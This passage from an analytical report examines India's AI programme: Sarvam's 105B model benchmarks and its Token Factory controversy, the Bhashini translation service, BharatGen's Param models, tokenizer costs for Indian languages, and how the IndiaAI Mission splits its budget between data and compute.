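In Sarvam's own tests, the 105B did about as well as three open-weight models of similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba.

| Test (score out of 100) | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
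| AIME 25 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Tau2 (customer-service tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |

This is a good result for a company less than three years old. The 105B model led on customer-service tasks, which require using tools over many steps. It did clearly worse than two of the three rivals at fixing bugs in real software, one of the most valuable commercial uses of AI.

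Sarvam wrote its own test for Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, each in both its native script and the Latin letters that people often use in messages, and had Google's Gemini 3 choose between pairs of answers. The 105B model won 90% of the comparisons on average. Including Latin script is sensible, but questions translated from English are a poor sample of what people in India ask, and a company that designs its own test will naturally choose the things it has worked on.

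The bigger problem is that all three rivals in the table came out between July and September 2025, so in March 2026 Sarvam had roughly matched open models of its own size that were six to eight months old. By December 2026 the gap had grown to well over a year, because rivals had released several newer generations and the 105B was still Sarvam's largest model.

Leading models have improved greatly since 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Sarvam's 105B model scored 11.2%, within the 8.5% to 14.3% range that Sarvam listed for four larger models from 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable could use tools such as web search, which raises scores, but tools cannot account for most of the 63-point difference. Leading open-weight models are also far ahead of Sarvam's. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian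 Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only about three months behind the best closed models.

Sarvam is now working on a model with more than a trillion parameters, again with the Mission's support. Size alone will not let it catch up with its competitors, since Moonshot released an open model of a trillion parameters in July 2025. Sarvam also has far fewer chips than its competitors. Dhruvaraj reported in August 2026 that Sarvam had access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and hoped to reach 10,000.

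Sarvam is also behind in users. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, and Google's Gemini had 229 million. Sarvam counted more than two million conversations a day across its services. Its best opportunities may be with large institutions that need Indian languages. Its technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system, and the insurer SBI Life is introducing Samvaad for 80 million customers.

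Other companies on the government's list have also released models, including a speech model from Gnani and a video generator from Avataar. In November 2026, Disrupts' *India's $1.1bn AI Mission backs homegrown models built for local use* reported on three Indian models that received funding from the Mission.

### The Token Factory dispute

In mid-November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets businesses use a range of AI models and pay by the token. A developer connects an application once and can then switch between models. Sarvam runs them all on GPUs in India and saves money by reusing computation when several requests begin with the same text.

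The catalogue includes the 105B, but most of its models are foreign. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists two models from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai's GLM series, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemma 4. In the same week, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported Raghavan's warning against depending on foreign AI.

Many people online accused Sarvam of abandoning its mission. It had become the best-known symbol of India's AI independence, with public money behind it, and it was now selling Chinese models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan thought it was fair to ask whether a company with preferential access to GPUs should build a business around foreign models, and argued that Sarvam should answer for the technology it had promised to develop. But they blamed the government more, for backing a few champions without creating the conditions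 for a wider industry.

The founders responded to the criticism in interviews for Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Raghavan said private investors had paid for all the chips behind Token Factory, and Kumar added that selling tokens brings in revenue for the expensive work of building models. They also argued that when an Indian company uses a model on a foreign server, its data may leave the country, whereas Token Factory keeps it in India.

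On 25 November S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said the ministry had found no misuse of the Mission's support and would continue to back the trillion-parameter model. According to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), he said that AI companies need revenue, that other startups had proposed similar services, and that the government itself uses open-weight models to stop data leaking abroad.

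Krishnan based his finding on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on people's experience of the service, and he did not mention an audit. Yotta's records should show what ran on the subsidised GPUs, so the ministry could check fairly easily. But Sarvam's account is plausible, because by November the company had raised about 30 times the value of its subsidy from investors and had its own supply of newer chips. The subsidy did save Sarvam money that it could spend elsewhere, but so would any subsidy to a company with more than one product.

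Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "sovereign". The critics use the word to mean made in India, and by that standard an Indian company selling DeepSeek's models is a step backwards. Sarvam uses it to mean located in India and, to a large extent, controlled from India. DeepSeek cannot see the questions that Token Factory's customers ask or switch off a model that Sarvam has already downloaded. Krishnan used both meanings, the first to explain what the Mission pays for and the second to defend Token Factory.

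Sarvam is right that running a Chinese model in India is safer than sending data to a server in China or the United States, but it protects less than the founders implied. A model keeps whatever political slant or hidden flaws its developer trained into it, wherever it runs. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models, which would leave Token Factory with ageing ones. And data in an Indian data centre can still be stolen. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan described underground markets where prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models sell for about $1,000 a terabyte. They also pointed out that India has no mature security standard for such companies.

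The usage figures are more worrying for the Mission than the question of misuse. Sarvam was already processing over 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Kumar put India's total consumption at a few trillion tokens a day, most of them imported, so one Chinese model on Sarvam's servers may account for a tenth or more of that total. Many customers who can use either Sarvam's model or DeepSeek's through the same service are evidently choosing DeepSeek's. Unless the trillion-parameter model changes their minds, the Mission will have paid for Indian models that Indian businesses do not prefer, even when an Indian company sells them.

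## BharatGen, Bhashini and the case for models in Indian languages

The usual argument for funding Indian models, even if many businesses prefer DeepSeek's, is that India needs AI in its own languages. Two public projects work on this. Bhashini is a translation and speech service that government bodies and companies can build into their own software. It is older than the IndiaAI Mission and has no line in its budget. BharatGen, a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, trains models from scratch. It started with another department's funding and later won the Mission's largest known award.

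### How Bhashini works

MeitY launched Bhashini, also known as the National Language Translation Mission, in July 2022. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology described its aim as speech-to-speech translation and a "voice-based internet" in Indian languages.

Suppose a patient who speaks Tamil is talking to a doctor who speaks Hindi. A speech recognition model turns the patient's speech into Tamil text, a translation model turns that into Hindi text, and a speech synthesis model reads the Hindi aloud. Because the steps are separate, Bhashini can replace a poor Tamil recogniser without changing the other models. But mistakes accumulate from step to step. If each model got nine sentences in ten right, only about 73% would come through all three steps without an error.

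Some of the models come from AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras that has received Bhashini funding. Its best-known translation model is IndicTrans2, from 2023. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) describes it as achieving state-of-the-art results across all 22 "scheduled" languages, the ones listed in India's constitution.

Many smaller languages had no digital data for models to learn from. Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in December 2026 that the project began by sending people into the field to describe pictures aloud and translate what they said. It now asks the public for voluntary contributions, and state governments run their own campaigns, some of them paid. Goa's campaign is for Konkani, according to IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026).

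PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) reports 1.2 million downloads, more than 450 active customers and over 350 models by February 2026. In August Sahdev cited a report of about 2.5 billion API calls (requests from other software) in 2026, and described each as a person bringing a sentence to a machine. That description probably overstates human use, because one spoken exchange can take several calls, and a website that translates its own pages makes calls without anyone speaking.

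Hospitals are among the users. At JIPMER, a public hospital in Puducherry, doctors can dictate patient histories, ward notes and discharge instructions into the records system. Dictation needs only speech recognition. AIIMS, another public hospital, uses Bhashini for conversations between doctors and patients who do not share a language, according to IANS's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026). A wrong word matters far more in a discharge instruction than on a web page, so the error rate in each language would be more useful to a hospital than the number of languages.

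### BharatGen's money

BharatGen began in September 2024 with ₹235 crore from the Department of Science and Technology, which is not part of MeitY. In September 2025 the IndiaAI Mission awarded it ₹988.6 crore, the largest of eight awards according to Business Today (2025). The award is ten times Sarvam's GPU subsidy and almost a tenth of the Mission's planned budget.

Other sources give different amounts for the Mission's support: ₹1,058 crore in the Department of Science and Technology's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen" as India's first sovereign multilingual and multimodal*, and ₹900 crore in Free Press Journal's *India Bets Big On Public Digital Infrastructure Model For AI With BharatGen* (2026). In November 2026, Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* still described the total as unsettled.

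Whatever its exact size, the award was a promise of future funding, since it is more than twice all the cash IndiaAI had received by February 2026. It probably isn't all compute subsidy, because together with Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore it comes to ₹1,087 crore, more than the ₹1,058 crore in compute subsidy that IndiaAI had committed to all model builders by October 2026. Either part of the award is a grant, or IndiaAI has yet to approve some of the computing.

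According to SMEStreet, Krishnan of MeitY said the money was for one year's work on models of around a trillion parameters. Fourteen months after the award, the largest BharatGen language model Kanchwala listed had 17 billion parameters.

### The Param models

BharatGen's first language model, PARAM-1, has 2.9 billion parameters and works in English and Hindi. Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) report in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* that they trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, about 2.8 trillion of them Hindi. They removed computer code and mathematics to keep it focused on ordinary language, and used up to 512 of Yotta's H100s at a time. By the rule of thumb applied to Sarvam's models above, the main training would have taken about 90,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost less than ₹1.5 crore at the Mission's H100 rate before subsidy.

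The team compared PARAM-1 with other models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. These are the scores in its results tables:

| Test (% correct) | PARAM-1 | Sarvam-1 | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | Gemma 2 (Google) | Llama 3.2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU, Hindi part (questions from Indian exams) | 30.2 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| MMLU in Hindi (academic knowledge) | 36.1 | 41.4 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
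| SANSKRITI (Indian culture, asked in English) | 60.2 | 52.6 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 55.5 |

Alibaba's model beat PARAM-1 on all three tests. Guessing would score about 25% on the first two, so none of these small models did well in Hindi.

The team's text is much more flattering than the tables, and some of it must be wrong. It gives PARAM-1 a score of 48.3% on the Hindi part of MILU, but the table lists 30.17%. PARAM-1's two scores on a Hindi test of common sense, 71.4% and 73.4%, are identical to its scores on the English version, while every rival dropped to between 31% and 44% in Hindi. Someone probably copied the English scores into the wrong table. PARAM-1's best credible result is for the quality of its written Hindi, which an older OpenAI model rated at 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for Sarvam-1 and less for Google's and Meta's models.

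BharatGen next made a 7-billion-parameter model that added 14 Indian languages, and then Param2, which covers all 22 scheduled languages and English. According to BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), Param2 uses 2.4 billion of its 17 billion parameters for each token, and BharatGen trained it on about 22 trillion tokens. It can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, about an eighth as many as Sarvam's 30B model.

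BharatGen presents its models as public goods that banks, hospitals and courts can run on their own machines, but Param2's licence forbids commercial use. A private bank would need separate permission to use it, but could use Sarvam's models freely. About seven months after Param2 was uploaded, AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing datasets and models, showed 94 downloads of it. Developers can also get BharatGen's models elsewhere, so the total is probably higher.

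BharatGen's other models may turn out to be more useful. They include speech recognition and speech synthesis models for 12 languages each. Faisal (2026) reported in *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* that Patram 1.5, which BharatGen released in November 2026, reads scanned forms and handwriting as images and flags anything it cannot read instead of guessing.

### Who needs AI in Indian languages?

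The case for spending public money on Indian models is roughly that most Indians are not comfortable in English, foreign models are worse in Indian languages, and companies will not fix this by themselves because they earn more from English speakers.

The claim about English is sound. In the 2011 census, about 129 million people, just over 10% of the population, named English as their first, second or third language. The share has surely grown since, but it is still far from a majority. Yet hundreds of millions of Indians already use ChatGPT. Many must be using it in an Indian language or in less than fluent English, so foreign companies are already meeting part of the need.

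### What a sentence costs

Foreign models used to be much more expensive in Indian languages. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The tokenizer learns from sample text which strings of letters are common enough to keep whole. If the sample is mostly English, English words stay in one piece while Tamil words break into fragments, sometimes smaller than a letter. Companies charge by the token, so the same passage costs more in Tamil than in English. The model also takes longer to process it and can take in less of it at once.

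When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in which the model introduces itself:

| Language | GPT-4's tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 |

At a dollar per million tokens, a million of these greetings would have cost $27 in English and $116 in Tamil with the older tokenizer. With the newer one, they would cost $24 in English and $35 in Tamil. The price in Hindi fell from 3.3 times the English price to 1.3 times.

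Pundalik and colleagues found that Meta's tokenizer used an average of 11.9 tokens per Tamil word and 15.9 per word of Odia, a language of eastern India. BharatGen's own tokenizer needed 2.2 and 1.8. But Sarvam-M, an earlier Sarvam model built on one from the French company Mistral, needed 17.2 for Odia, so a model from an Indian developer does not necessarily have a good tokenizer. BharatGen trained PARAM-1 with an Nvidia tokenizer instead of its own.

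The remaining extra cost is small compared with the price differences between models. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam plans to charge a fifth of what its global rivals do for its trillion-parameter model. That price would save a Tamil user far more than a better tokenizer could.

### Which models are better?

OpenAI's IndQA benchmark, released in November 2025, has 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, written by 261 experts. GPT-5 scored only about 35%, partly because OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its best models at the time got wrong. OpenAI published no scores for Indian models, so the results don't show whether Indian or foreign models do better.

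Academic tests have compared Indian and foreign models directly, though mostly small or old ones. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) covers Indian agriculture, law, finance and traditional medicine. In one set of 21 scores, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B beat PARAM-1 every time, usually by more than 30 points, but it is about 40 times larger. A fairer comparison is with a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM, which PARAM-1 beat on 11 of the 21 scores. PARAM-1's focus on India gave it little advantage over an American model of similar size.

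Models can also fail to produce a fact in an Indian language that they can produce in English. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) tested foreign models on factual questions. In Assamese, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 64% right, and 84% when the prompt told it to translate the question into English before answering. A very small Meta model got worse with translation, presumably because it translated badly. For factual questions at least, a foreign model combined with good translation might do much of what people want from an Indian one, and Bhashini already provides translation.

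The most thorough survey is *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), by two authors at the government's identity authority. It found no Indian-language test for which all the main Indian developers report results. Sarvam reports results for both its models on its own test, but only for the smaller one on MILU. BharatGen uses a different set of tests for Param2. One test of less-resourced languages, *IndicParam* (2025), covers both Param2 and Sarvam's 30B model, but some of its authors work with BharatGen.

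Indian models are well behind leading foreign ones on widely used general tests. On BrowseComp, which asks models to find obscure facts on the web, Agarwal and Jain list 49.5% for Sarvam's 105B and 91.2% for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* repeats the claim that Mission-backed models beat leading foreign ones on some regional tests. This may well be true of reading documents in Indian languages, but nobody has shown it for general use in those languages.

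Agarwal and Jain found standard test results in the areas they surveyed for only three of the twelve teams chosen by February 2026, and broad results only for Sarvam. They point out, fairly, that a missing score does not prove a model is weak, but it leaves taxpayers with little assurance that the model is good. MeitY could make a common Indian-language test a condition of support, and running one would cost very little compared with the GPUs.

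### Will companies do it anyway?

The market looks less likely to neglect Indian languages than it did in 2024. In October 2026 Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described some 2.8 trillion tokens of training text in 22 Indian languages, about as much as all the Hindi in PARAM-1's training. Nvidia made the text by translating English documents with one of Google's open models. A month earlier, Nvidia had joined AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, in releasing open models for speech, translation and reading printed text, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models*. Nvidia has a commercial reason to give such models away, because it sells more chips when more people build models.

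But translated text covers only what the English documents discussed, so a model learns little from it about how Hindi speakers in Bihar describe a crop disease. Its quality also depends on how well Google's model already handles the language. Nvidia gave lower priority to ten of the languages, which together have less than 12% of the tokens. Companies are therefore likely to support Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, and much less likely to support Bodo or Santali.

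### What remains of the case

Speech is the best remaining argument for models in Indian languages. Many of the people the government most wants to reach do not read or write easily, and someone has to record their accents and dialects because translating English web pages cannot produce them. This supports paying for recordings and speech models, but not necessarily for a trillion-parameter language model.

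Offline use is a good reason to want open-weight models, but it isn't a reason to prefer Indian ones. A court without an internet connection can run Gemma or DeepSeek on its own computers just as it can run Param2. A small model is also cheap to run, whoever made it.

Control is a stronger reason to build models in India. If foreign companies stopped publishing their models, India would need people who knew how to train new ones, and people learn this by training models. This is an argument for keeping a few capable teams at work, even when their models are behind foreign ones, but it would apply equally to models that worked only in English.

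### Data or chips?

If the main shortage is of recordings and text in smaller languages, the Mission's budget looks lopsided. The datasets platform gets less than 2% of the total, while the Mission promised about five times that amount to BharatGen alone.

Sahdev argued that data is getting scarcer while computing gets cheaper. Machine-written text is filling the web, and models that learn from it lose rare words and regional usage first. Privacy rules are making material produced by people more expensive to collect. Some languages survive mainly among old people and may be impossible to record later. He wanted additional money to be spent on paying people to record their languages and on digitising court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes.

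The loss of elderly speakers is his strongest point, because no later budget can reverse it. The under-2% figure exaggerates the neglect, however, since Bhashini collects data outside the Mission and BharatGen has its own data project, Bharat Data Sagar. The Mission has also spent so little of its outlay that MeitY could pay for a large recording programme without taking money from compute, if the Ministry of Finance released the funds.

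The government's existing answer is AIKosh. PIB counted 7,541 datasets and 273 models there in February 2026. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or between three and four downloads per dataset. AIKosh mostly gathers data that ministries and other organisations already hold, which saves developers time but will not produce new recordings for languages that have none.

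Sahdev also suggested treating Bhashini's traffic as a national record of how Indians speak. Such a record would be valuable and would cost much less than fieldwork. But a patient who talks to a doctor through Bhashini is there for treatment, so MeitY would need separate consent before keeping the conversation to train a model.
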